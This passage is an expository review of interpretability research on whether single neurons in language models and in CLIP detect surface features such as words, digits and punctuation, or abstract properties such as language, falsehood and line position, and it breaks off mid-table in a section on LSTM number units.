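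Splitting would blur the line between surface features and abstract ones. "MAX" could be a constant in code or a shouted word, and only the surrounding text shows which. If the larger model replaced a neuron for that spelling with neurons for its different uses, the new neurons would not detect surface features.

### Prefixes and suffixes

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for neurons that detect particular prefixes and suffixes. Sparse probes did poorly, but a probe on the whole layer was fairly accurate, so these affixes were distributed over many neurons. They are an exception to the idea that surface features get their own neurons, since they are as visible in the token as a capital letter.

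They attribute the result to the token embedding, the vector that each token starts with in the residual stream. The embedding already contains the information about the affix, so they think the model is unlikely to use a neuron to detect it. But the embedding also contains the information about digits and capitals, for which sparse probes worked better. The same explanation would rule out neurons for all eleven spelling properties.

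How much a feature helps predict the next word may matter more. After a digit, another digit or a unit of measurement becomes more likely, so a model can predict better by treating digits alike. Knowing that a word starts with "re" helps much less in predicting what follows. This is only a guess, and it fits suffixes less well, since an ending such as "-ly" does help predict the next word.

At least one neuron in a newer model is a possible exception. Arora and colleagues list a neuron in layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the description "words ending in 'un'". A language model generated 20 candidate descriptions, and this was the one from which a second model could best predict the neuron's activity. This is weaker evidence than measured precision and recall, but it suggests that a single neuron can respond to a word ending.

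### Neurons for particular words

The cleanest detectors in ordinary models respond to individual words. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched for them in OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron that isn't firing is exactly zero and nobody has to choose a threshold. They ran over 5 million tokens through the models and applied a test with three steps:

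1. Find neurons for which one to five different tokens account for at least 95% of activations.
2. Of those tokens, keep the ones that activate the neuron at least 95% of the time they appear.
3. Count the neuron as a token detector if the remaining tokens still account for at least 95% of its activations.

A neuron passes if its precision and recall are both at least 0.95 for its small group of tokens, which means its F1 is also at least 0.95. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 such neurons, about 0.2% of its 2.4 million. The tokens in a group were usually forms of the same word, such as "school", "School", "schools" and "schooling". No layer covered more than about 1,500 tokens, but each layer covered mostly new ones. Across the whole model, over 10,000 tokens had a detector, which is about a fifth of the vocabulary.

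So ordinary training can produce nearly perfect single-neuron detectors without any special pressure. But the limit of five tokens excludes most of the categories in question. A perfect comma or newline neuron could pass the test, while a perfect digit neuron would fail because it would respond to at least ten tokens, "0" to "9". The count of 5,351 is therefore evidence about words, and we can learn little from it about classes of characters.

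Larger OPT models had more token detectors, which seems to conflict with the Pythia result that small models were sometimes the sparsest. Both results make sense if larger models use their extra neurons for narrower concepts. A large model has enough neurons for one to detect "school", and may rely less on a general neuron for capitals. Design differences could also matter. Voita and colleagues did not find the same concentration on a few tokens in the 350-million-parameter OPT model, which normalises the stream after each layer instead of before it.

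They also examined the vectors that the detectors write into the stream, and found that over 80% pointed away from the tokens that had activated the neuron. The "school" detector made "girl", "boy" and "district" more likely and "school" less likely. These neurons appear to remove the current token from the stream to make room for the prediction. This might be one reason capitals were hard to read near the end of Oskin's model.

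### Which neurons reappear in another training run?

A neuron could detect a surface feature in one model by accident. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared copies of three small models trained from different random starting weights. For each neuron, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other copies over 100 million tokens. They subtracted the best correlation after randomly rotating the other copy's layers, and called the neuron universal if the difference averaged more than 0.5. For example, a neuron whose best matches averaged 0.85, against 0.25 after rotation, would score 0.60 and count as universal.

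Only 1.23% of neurons in GPT2-medium, 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small had a close counterpart in other copies of the model trained with the same architecture and data. A neuron without a counterpart may still have a clear meaning, since another copy could divide the same work differently among its neurons.

To identify what the universal neurons respond to, the team wrote several hundred automated tests, using labels such as "all capitals" and "contains a digit" and the output of a grammar tagger. Each test measures how much of a neuron's variance the label accounts for:

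1 − [(1 − β) × Var(*a* | label absent) + β × Var(*a* | label present)] / Var(*a*)

Here *a* is the neuron's activation and β is the share of tokens with the label. A high score is harder to reach than a high AUC. The imaginary newline unit with an AUC of 0.995 would score only 0.49.

The most common type was the unigram neuron, which fires on one word or piece of a word. These neurons were mostly in the first two layers, and many had near duplicates. The embedding already identifies each token, but the researchers suggest that the neurons extend it, because GPT2-medium's embedding has only 1,024 numbers per token to distinguish about 50,000 tokens. Some of the neurons also distinguished a word standing alone from the same letters inside a longer word, which is further evidence that a model can use neurons for information the embedding already contains.

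For 18 of the 26 letters, GPT2-medium had a universal neuron that fired most strongly on the letter alone and more weakly on tokens beginning with it. These neurons come close to detecting one-letter prefixes, so the failure to find affix neurons doesn't apply to every kind of word beginning.

One punctuation neuron fired almost exactly when the *previous* token contained a comma, so it detected a very simple relation between tokens rather than a surface feature of the current one. Neurons of this type were most common in layers 4 to 6. Other neurons affected the surface form of the *next* token. One made tokens that begin with a space more likely and other tokens less likely, and another suppressed tokens containing an opening parenthesis.

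The earlier Pythia study found neurons that always fired on punctuation that ends a sentence and raised the probability of most capitalised tokens. They also raised the probability of "amazon" and "wordpress", which makes sense after a dot in a web address, so "end of sentence" is probably too narrow a description of these neurons.

The comparison of training runs excluded newline tokens from its correlations, so it can't show whether a newline neuron, the clearest case in Oskin's experiment, tends to reappear from one run to another.

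In a follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) tracked five copies of GPT2-small during training. The universal share rose from 4.7% at 100,000 steps to 5.7% at 300,000, and over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later checkpoints. The share depends heavily on the threshold. At 300,000 steps it was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6. Removing the universal neurons damaged predictions most in the first layer, where unigram neurons are common. Nandan and colleagues also report that removing all the other neurons, about 94% of the total, had little effect, which would be remarkable and needs replication.

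### Punctuation and numerals below zero

Newer models mostly use smooth nonlinearities such as GELU, which let small negative values through. An input of −0.5 becomes about −0.15, while an input of −3 becomes about −0.004. A neuron can therefore distinguish two tokens even when its input is negative for both. Anyone who looks only at the text that activates a neuron most strongly will miss this difference.

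In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) searched for neurons that produce very different values for similar inputs. For random pairs of tokens, they divided the difference in a neuron's value before the nonlinearity by the distance between the two input vectors. In the second feed-forward layer of Pythia 1.4B, neuron 4606 separated punctuation from other tokens, neuron 5776 separated numerals, neuron 6984 separated determiners such as "the", and neuron 1168 separated the word "and".

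These are the most specific punctuation and numeral neurons named in the work described here, but the evidence comes from the 50 pairs that each neuron separated most. Punctuation was much more common in neuron 4606's top pairs than in ordinary text, but we can't infer from this how many punctuation marks the neuron misses or how often other tokens get similar values. The numeral label also comes from a part-of-speech tagger, which counts both "seven" and "7" as numerals. A fair test would compare the numeral neuron's scores for digits and for number words.

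Kong and colleagues have stronger evidence for groups of neurons. They ranked neurons by how far their values departed from a bell curve, a measure that closely tracks how sharply a neuron separates similar inputs. They set the negative inputs of the top 1% in each layer to zero, which affects about 4,600 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. When the models had to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, where guessing scores 50%, Llama's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 55.2%. Mistral 7B's fell from 84.6% to 54.6%, but Qwen3 8B's fell only from 84.8% to 78.6%. Doing the same to a random 1% of neurons barely changed the scores.

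The researchers also applied the change to a much larger set of low-ranked neurons, sized to damage general text prediction as much as changing the top neurons did. Accuracy on the grammar test rose slightly in Llama and Mistral, so the top neurons have a particular connection to grammar in those two models. In Llama, the extra prediction errors fell mainly on determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles. But thousands of neurons were involved, so the experiment can't show that the model depends on any one punctuation neuron.

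Other studies of larger models also examine groups of neurons. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) sorts Llama 3 neurons by the part of speech of the word the model is about to predict, instead of the current word. It keeps the most influential 5% in each layer, which is hundreds of neurons. Arora and colleagues describe much smaller circuits and report supporting results in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Their results suggest that neurons are still useful units for studying newer models, but their experiments don't measure how well a single neuron detects digits.

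The evidence for single neurons is strongest for individual words and weakest for affixes:

| Surface category | Evidence for a single neuron | Model and layer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 5,351 neurons with precision and recall of at least 0.95 | OPT 66B, first half of the layers | Voita and colleagues |
| Particular words and word pieces | Most common type among neurons that recur across training runs | GPT2-medium, mostly the first two layers | Gurnee and colleagues, 2024 |
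| First letter | Recurring neurons for 18 of 26 letters | GPT2-medium | Gurnee and colleagues, 2024 |
| Capitals, digits and whitespace | One-neuron probes; average F1 of 0.83 across all properties, including non-surface ones | Seven Pythia models, best layer for each property | Gurnee and colleagues, 2023 |
| Numerals | Neuron 5776 separates them from similar inputs; no detection score | Pythia 1.4B, second layer | Kong and colleagues |
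| Punctuation | Neuron 4606 separates it from similar inputs; no detection score | Pythia 1.4B, second layer | Kong and colleagues |
| Comma in the previous token | One neuron fires almost exactly when it is present | GPT2-medium; this type is most common in layers 4 to 6 | Gurnee and colleagues, 2024 |
| Prefixes and suffixes | Sparse probes did poorly, though whole-layer probes were fairly accurate | Pythia | Gurnee and colleagues, 2023 |
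| Words ending in "un" | Automatically generated description of one neuron | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, layer 30 | Arora and colleagues |

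## Which token patterns lack a neuron, and which abstract properties have one?

In the Pythia models, Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that tracked French text, Go code and patent documents, while the neurons that detected fixed phrases also fired on many unrelated phrases. These results are nearly the opposite of what a simple version of Oskin's division would predict, which is that a phrase such as "social security" has its own neuron, because its spelling identifies it, and that a property such as being written in French does not.

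### Phrases that share their neurons

Pythia's tokenizer splits "social security" into two tokens, so a neuron that detects the phrase must use information from both. Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 such phrases whose meaning differs from that of their separate words, including "prime factors", "living room" and "side effects". For each phrase, they collected 2,000 snippets ending in the phrase, 4,000 ending in its first word and then a different token, and 4,000 ending in a different token and then its second word. They then trained probes on the activations at each snippet's last token.

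For every phrase, many single neurons separated the snippets almost perfectly. But the probe only had to distinguish "social security", for example, from pairs like "social media" and "national security". In ordinary text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of other phrases. One neuron in the 70-million-parameter model responded both to "prime factors" and to the fragment "International Coven". When the researchers ran 10 billion tokens through the model, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations came from the "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". A person who relied on only the probe or only the strongest activations would therefore have mistaken it for a detector of "prime factors" or of German word fragments, respectively.

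A neuron can also score highly for other concepts without being specific to them. Another neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations in full documents. Most of the rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to affect the score.

No single neuron isolated "social security", but the sum of three neurons in the same layer did so almost perfectly. To see why a sum helps, suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 on "social security" and up to 1.5 on other phrases, which are different for each neuron. No threshold on one neuron can isolate "social security". The sum is 3 on "social security" and at most 1.5 on anything else, so a threshold of 2 on the sum works. This only requires that the neurons' other phrases don't overlap much, a condition that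 is easier to satisfy because two different phrases can't end at the same token.

To test whether neurons detect phrases better than arbitrary directions in the layer, the researchers multiplied the activations by a random matrix, which replaces each neuron with a random mixture of all the neurons in the layer. They compared the 50 best neurons with the 50 best mixtures on each phrase, averaging over five random matrices. The neurons scored higher in the early layers of the 1-billion-parameter model. We would expect this if each phrase depends on a few neurons, because a random mixture dilutes them with thousands of others. If the phrases lay along arbitrary directions, neurons and mixtures should have scored about the same.

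Usually one to five neurons stood out for a phrase, though the rest of the top 50 also scored well. So each phrase is spread over a small and fairly specific group of neurons. These neurons' advantage over random mixtures may be larger than measured, because the snippets were easy to classify and their surrounding words could have helped the mixtures too.

### French, Go and patents

Gurnee and colleagues expected that properties of a whole passage would be more likely to have dedicated neurons. They tested nine languages using proceedings of the European Parliament, nine programming languages using code from GitHub, and nine sources of training text, one of which was the US patent office.

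The labels in these datasets apply to whole excerpts of about 512 tokens, so the researchers trained each probe on a neuron's average activation over an excerpt. Averaging can make a neuron look like a better detector than it is. A neuron that fires only on French nouns has a higher average on French excerpts, so it will look like a French neuron even if it doesn't fire on most French words. Averaging also amplifies weak signals. Suppose a neuron's activation is only a tenth of a standard deviation higher on French tokens. Its AUC is 0.53 on single tokens, barely better than guessing, but about 0.94 when averaged over 512 independent tokens. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

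The researchers therefore recorded the activation on every token. Some neurons were active on most tokens inside their context and on few outside it. Such a neuron can do more than recognise individual words, as a lookup table with one entry per token would. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but the Go neuron fired on it only when the surrounding code was in Go.

The models also used these neurons, though to very different degrees. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The loss on other languages barely changed. The larger model may have several neurons that carry the same information. This would fit Arora and colleagues' finding that, in Llama 3.1 8B, several neurons separated Arabic from other languages with an AUC of 1.000 but no single neuron controlled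 the output language.

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) studied a German neuron in the 70-million-parameter model more closely. The neuron distinguished German from English with an F1 score of 0.97. Fixing it at its average value for English text raised the loss on German text by more than 10%. The neuron directly makes common German words more likely, and it also enables neurons in later layers that complete common three-token German sequences.

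Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons that detected German with an F1 score of at least 0.85 at some point during training. Most had no noticeable effect on the loss when ablated, and the model soon unlearned most of them.

### Is "French" an abstract property?

A neuron for French clearly depends on more than the current token, but it might not represent anything very abstract. It could be keeping a tally of surface clues:

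score = Σ log [P(tokenᵢ | French) / P(tokenᵢ | not French)]

The sum here covers the tokens read so far. If three tokens are each three times as common in French as in other text, their combined evidence is 27 to 1 for French. Each token alone is weak evidence, and the calculation uses no grammar.

This account fits Quirke and colleagues' finding that the circuit feeding the German neuron partly tracks how common individual tokens are in German. A tally that gave recent tokens the most weight would also explain why the French neuron fires on French names in text that isn't French, and why many of the code neurons stop firing inside comments, which are usually in ordinary English.

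In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) rewrote Hindi, Chinese and other languages in Latin letters, changing the script but not the language, and checked whether the same neurons still marked each language. To select neurons, they measured how often each one fired in each language and calculated the entropy of that distribution. Entropy is zero if a neuron fires in only one language and highest if it fires equally often in all of them. They then compared the sets of neurons selected for the original and rewritten text by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

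In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between the neurons selected for the original text and those selected for the romanised text was typically below 0.3. Two sets of 100 neurons with that overlap would share fewer than about 46. The romanised text did not activate the English neurons either. Shuffling the words, which destroys the grammar but keeps the spelling, changed the selected neurons much less. The separation between scripts also appeared in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

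So most of these neurons seem to depend on spelling and vocabulary, though this is uncertain for two reasons. A program romanised the Hindi text, and the result may not resemble what Hindi speakers type in Latin letters, so the model may have seen little text like it. Also, a criterion based on how often a neuron fires can miss neurons that mark a language in another way. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) identifies some that take characteristic negative values on one language, and reports that these have a different function from neurons that mark it with positive values.

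French also uses nearly the same alphabet as English, so the French neuron must respond to finer clues, such as accents, common words or word endings. I expect the patent neuron responds to similar clues, since patents use a distinctive vocabulary.

These neurons are still exceptions to the idea that single neurons detect only token patterns, because their activity depends on many tokens. But they don't show that a single neuron can detect a property that depends on grammar or meaning.

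### Spider-Man in photographs, drawings and print

The best-known neurons for abstract concepts are in CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained to match images with captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons in CLIP that respond to the same concept in different media. One responded to photographs of spiders, the printed word "spider", and Spider-Man in costume or in a drawing. These images share almost no shapes or colours, so a tally of simple clues is a less convincing explanation for this neuron than for one that detects French.

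The announcement, OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, compares this neuron to a human neuron that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. It also describes a finance neuron that responded to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Adding that string to a picture of a dog could make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank, so a surface pattern was enough to activate the neuron and change the model's output.

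Even in CLIP, some concepts seemed to have no neuron. The model could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes from which neighbourhood, but researchers couldn't find a San Francisco neuron. The concept also didn't seem to break down into neurons for "California" and "city". The researchers suspected that the model represented it as a direction over many neurons or in some more complicated way.

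Later work shows that a neuron can respond to an abstract concept without responding only to that concept, much like the phrase neurons in Pythia. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied how neurons affect the output through later attention layers. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, but it typically corresponded to several concepts, often unrelated ones such as ships and cars. They used these accidental pairings to generate images that fooled the model. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) describes a neuron that is most active on butterflies, but still finds unrelated images after splitting neurons' effects by attention head.

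### False statements

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for a neuron that detects falsehood, using a dataset of true and false completions of factual sentences. Probes that used only a few neurons did poorly. Accuracy kept improving as the probes used more neurons, reaching 90% in the best layer with about 1,024.

This figure probably doesn't show how many neurons the concept needs. The researchers shortlisted 1,024 neurons per layer before training any probe, so accuracy may have stopped improving because the probe had no more neurons to use. They also think the probe detected a pattern of confusion that follows an unexpected word, rather than falsehood, because false completions are usually surprising.

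More recent studies test whether neurons reveal that a model's own answer is wrong. *H-Neurons* (2025) reports that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons can distinguish invented answers from faithful ones. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the analysis on two models with 4 billion parameters, using probes of between two and nine of about 348,000 neurons. Performance varied widely with the questions. For the general-purpose model, Gemma 3 4B, eight neurons reached an AUC of 0.97 on biomedical questions, while four neurons reached only 0.63 on a set of web searches.

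Part of the success may come from how the labels were made. Cavus and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions the model got right every time or wrong every time. A neuron that detected obscure topics would do well on this test without representing anything about truth.

The selected neurons were also far from unique. Of the 22 selected in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with an unselected neuron. This is partly because the probes keep the number of neurons small by penalising the sum of the absolute weights. If two neurons are identical, a weight of 1 on one gives the same penalty as a weight of 0.5 on each, so the choice between them is arbitrary. A penalty on squared weights is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so it favours splitting the weight between them. When the researchers penalised squared weights instead,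 at most a quarter of the original neurons remained among the top-ranked ones.

Suppressing nine of the neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, while suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. *Truth Neurons* (2025) reports that suppressing 114 neurons in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters reduced its accuracy on a truthfulness test from 55.6% to 49.9%, while suppressing random neurons made almost no difference. These results suggest that a small group of neurons can carry useful information about wrong answers, but they don't identify a single neuron that detects falsehood. Many other small groups probably carry the same information.

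### Clause labels for neurons that nearly always fire

A single neuron for clause structure would challenge Oskin's division more directly. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) gives labels of this kind to seven neurons in the last feed-forward layer of the smallest GPT-2. It labels Neuron 2 "clausal continuation" because the neuron fires on words like "and" and "but" in the middle of a clause but does not fire at clause boundaries. Its labels for the others include "discourse coherence" and "argument structure".

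These neurons fire on 79 to 91% of all tokens, and Balogh selected them partly for firing on more than 75%. Neuron 2 fires on 88% of tokens, so if "and", "but" and "also" in mid-clause made up 5% of the text, at most 6% of its firings could be on them, which is far too imprecise for a detector.

The definition of firing also makes the rates hard to interpret. Balogh counts a neuron as firing when its output is above 0.1 or below −0.1. With GELU, that happens when the input is between about −1.5 and −0.25 or above about 0.18. A neuron whose inputs followed a standard bell curve and were unrelated to language would count as firing on about 76% of tokens.

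Neuron 2 might be more informative when it is inactive, which happens on about 12% of tokens. If most of those tokens were clause boundaries, its inactivity would be a good signal of a boundary. Checking this would require labelled boundaries and the precision and recall of that signal, which Balogh doesn't report.

Better evidence suggests that the seven neurons together track how predictable the text is. The layer raised the probability of the correct next token by an average of 0.187 when none of them fired, and lowered it by 0.020 when all seven did. The model's confidence in its top prediction before the layer acted also rose with the number of firing neurons, from 0.057 to 0.249. The tokens on which all seven fired were mostly punctuation and function words. The neurons could therefore be responding to easy, familiar text, with the clause labels describing some of the places where it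 occurs. These results come from one model and one collection of Wikipedia articles.

### Several concepts at different activation levels

A polysemantic neuron is a poor detector if we know only that it is active, because any of its concepts could be present. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that the size of the activation often shows which one is. They recorded activations on texts with known topics and found that the activations for each topic formed roughly a bell curve, centred at a different value. In one example from a Llama model, typical activations corresponded to technology news, higher ones to technology mixed with business, and lower ones to technology mixed with world news or sport.

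If the ranges were cleanly separated, the usual scores would miss some concepts entirely. Suppose sport always gives activations between 0 and 1, technology between 1 and 2, and business between 2 and 3, with equal numbers of sport and business texts. A single activation is enough to identify the topic. But technology has an AUC of 0.5, because half of the other texts have lower activations and half have higher ones. A later ReLU neuron whose only input is this activation couldn't isolate technology either, since its output can't rise and then fall as the input increases.

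The measured separation is much weaker than this. Haider and colleagues assign each concept the range of activations within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean. If the activations for two concepts follow equally wide bell curves with means three standard deviations apart, the AUC between them is 0.98, but the range for one concept contains 31% of the activations for the other. If the means are one standard deviation apart, it contains 93%.

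To test the ranges, they tried to make models fail on one topic without affecting the others. They either zeroed the selected neurons completely or zeroed them only when the activation fell in the topic's range. The figures below are for news topics, and show the fall in accuracy in percentage points:

| Model | Method | Target topic | Other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Zero the whole neuron | 87 | 16 |
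| GPT-2 | Zero only the range | 85 | 6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Zero the whole neuron | 93 | 66 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Zero only the range | 94 | 48 |

Using ranges reduced the side effects in both models, but accuracy on the other topics still fell by 48 points in Llama, so the ranges must overlap a good deal across the selected neurons. The interventions involved 50% of the neurons in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama, so they tested large groups of neurons.

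Haider and colleagues use "neuron" for a coordinate of a layer's output, where there is less reason to expect each coordinate to have a meaning. Their measure can also overstate polysemanticity. They call a coordinate salient for a topic if it is among the 30% with the largest activations, so a coordinate that is large on all text counts as salient for every topic. More than 60% of the salient coordinates were the same for positive and negative film reviews, compared with 30% expected by chance, but some of these may respond to neither sentiment.

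The same problem affects a result in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026). They found that grammar and meaning occupy separate subspaces of a language model's representation, even though the same units are involved in both. They apparently measured layer outputs too, so we would expect this overlap.

Their experiments on small recurrent networks are more informative because they measured units after the nonlinearity. They trained networks on 11 cognitive tasks and examined two that have no computation in common: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. They checked whether removing one group of units damaged only one task, using an index on which zero means no selective damage. Networks with softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, scored 0.59, while networks with tanh, which squeezes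 values into the range from −1 to 1, scored 0.00. The tanh networks scored 0.37 when the researchers rotated the axes before removing anything. The tasks were the same, so whether a function had its own units depended on the nonlinearity as well as on how abstract the function was.

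## How do networks carry structure that spans many tokens?

A newline token is among the easiest things to detect in text, but predicting where the next one will come can be much harder. Old emails, court rulings and source code often have a maximum line length, so a language model predicts better if it can tell whether the next word will fit. That depends on how many characters the line already has, how long the earlier lines were, and how long the next word is. The model isn't given any of these lengths directly, because it receives each token as an arbitrary code number, not a string of letters.

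In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in 2024, solves this problem. They removed the line breaks from prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, the model predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line. In their main example, lines can have up to 50 characters and the current one has 42. The word "tin" would fit, since a space and three letters bring the line to 46. "Aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should predict a newline instead.

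### A count as a position on a curve

The team started from a dictionary of 10 million features that a second network had learned from Haiku's activations. Ten of these features clearly depend on the number of characters so far in the line. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The ranges overlap, so for most counts two features are active, and their relative strengths show roughly where in the overlap the count lies. The ranges are wider for larger counts, so the features represent those counts less precisely.

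The researchers then averaged the residual stream in layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. These 150 average vectors lie along a twisting curve, a bit like a helix, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variance. If the model stored the count as one number, the vectors would lie along a straight line. Rebuilding them from the ten features alone gives nearly the same curve with slight kinks, so the features and the curve describe the same representation.

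A single weighted sum of the stream after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985 and a typical error of only 4 or 5 characters, which makes the curve easy to miss. The prediction works because a helix has an axis, and a regression can find a direction along which the curve advances fairly steadily. The team began with one-dimensional probes like this and made little progress. A probe can recover a quantity accurately and still give the wrong idea of how the model represents it.

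### Why one number is not enough

Attention compares tokens using dot products, which makes it awkward to represent a quantity as a single number. An attention layer has several heads, each of which computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from every earlier token. The head copies information mostly from the tokens whose keys have the largest dot products with the query. Haiku represents the line width at newline tokens and the current count at the current token, so a head has to compare them with a dot product.

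If the count *i* and the width *k* were single numbers, their dot product would be *i* × *k*. For 42 characters, the product is 2,100 on a 50-character line and 4,200 on a 100-character line, even though the longer line is less than half full. So no threshold on the product can show when a line is nearly full.

Now suppose that each character moves a point 2 degrees around a circle, so that *i* characters correspond to an angle θᵢ. Then

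(cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ) · (cos θₖ, sin θₖ) = cos(θᵢ − θₖ)

The result depends only on the difference between count and width, and it is largest when they are equal. If the head first rotates the count by 16 degrees, the result is largest when eight characters remain, whatever the width.

With one slow circle, a mismatch of eight characters is hard to detect because it lowers the result only from 1 to 0.96. Adding a second circle that turns 12 degrees per character makes it easier. The two results sum to 2 for a perfect match and 0.86 for a mismatch of eight. But at a mismatch of 30 characters, the second circle has made a full turn, and the sum rises back to 1.5. Haiku's curve is only roughly a combination of circles, but it has the same side effect. The vectors for two counts become less similar as the counts move apart, then more similar again. The researchers call this ringing and show that it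 arises when many distinguishable values have to share a few dimensions.

Storing the count as a single number would also make large counts hard to tell apart. Each layer rescales the stream before using it, which preserves the vector's direction but not its length. Suppose the rest of the vector has length 10 and the count is the length of a component at right angles to it. Going from 1 to 2 turns the vector by 5.6 degrees, but going from 100 to 101 turns it by only 0.06 degrees. Placing the counts along a curve that stays at about the same distance from the origin avoids this problem.

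The curve also lets a single ReLU neuron detect a middle range, because the curve bends towards the neuron's weights and then away again. A ReLU neuron that reads a single number can't do this, as the example with sport, technology and business showed. A neuron that reads from the curve could be an excellent detector of "between 35 and 55 characters", but its value wouldn't give the count, since counts on either side of its peak can produce the same value. Gurnee and his co-authors concentrated on learned features and attention heads, so we don't know how well the best feed-forward neuron in Haiku detects any of these ranges.

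### From the count to the line break

Haiku has heads that make the comparison much as the circle example suggests. In the residual stream, the vectors for a count and for the equal width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After multiplication by the weights of what the team calls a boundary head, the similarity is close to 1, and each count best matches a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous newline when the line is almost full. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

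One boundary head can't measure the remaining space by itself, because its output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The outputs of other heads change most at other distances, and the sum of all the heads' outputs distinguishes all the values that matter. As the remaining space varies, this sum follows another curve, in two dimensions.

Late in the network, the space remaining and the length of the likely next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a single weighted sum can compare them. On real text, such a sum predicted with an AUC of 0.91 whether the next token should be a newline. Some individual learned features are also active only when the next word would overrun the line. So the model spreads the count over several dimensions, but the newline prediction it computes from the count, which depends on even more of the text, is close to a single number.

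The character count comes mainly from attention heads in the first two layers. Feed-forward layers affect it only about a quarter as much. In the first layer, an important head attends to the previous newline for the first several tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The amount of attention on the newline indicates roughly how many tokens ago it was. The head in effect multiplies that number by the average token length, about four characters, and corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Each head's output moves along a nearly straight line, but different heads change at different points in the line of text, so their sum follows a curve. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads over two layers reach 0.97.

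The researchers tested this account by changing the representation. When they removed the count's subspace at one early layer, the loss rose sharply on newlines but very little on other tokens. In the aluminum example, they also subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average vector for a different one. Doing this in only six dimensions, at the last two tokens and in three early layers, changed whether the model broke the line.

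The researchers could also disrupt the count by changing the prompt. The string "@@" marks positions in files that list changes to code, where it makes sense to start counting from somewhere other than a newline. When they inserted it into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had a moderate effect, and the few that disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code. The heads seem to find the start of a line partly by surface cues, which can be misleading.

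### Recurrent cells that remember

Older networks sometimes tracked the position in a line with a single unit. A recurrent network reads text one step at a time, and the state left by each step is an input to the next, where, as *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes it, it serves as longer-term context. The most successful kind was the LSTM, whose memory cells follow the rule

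*c*ₜ = *f*ₜ*c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ*g*ₜ

Here *c*ₜ is the cell's content at step *t*, and *g*ₜ is a candidate for new content. The forget gate *f*ₜ and the input gate *i*ₜ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. As long as *f*ₜ stays at 1 and *i*ₜ stays at 0, the cell's content doesn't change.

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. One cell's value started high on each line and fell a little with every character until the next newline. Another cell stayed on inside quotation marks, in one case for about 230 characters, even though training had passed error signals back through only 100 characters. The novel's text has a line break about every 70 characters, and the LSTM predicted these breaks much better than a model that could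 see only the previous 20 characters.

The line-position cell shows that one number can track position in a line approximately. It probably lost resolution along the line, as described above. If a cell started each line at 1 and kept 97% of its value at each character, it would fall by 0.03 at the first character but by only 0.004 at the seventieth, where precision matters most. Karpathy and colleagues identified the cells by colouring text according to each cell's activity. They didn't measure the cells' precision and recall or ablate them, so we can't tell how accurate the cells were or how much the network's predictions depended on them.

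The evidence for grammatical number is much better. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied an LSTM with 1,300 units that other researchers had trained on Wikipedia. They set each unit to zero in turn and checked whether the network still preferred the right form of the verb. Two units stood out:

| Sentence | Intact network | Without the plural unit | Without the singular unit |
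|---|---|---|---|
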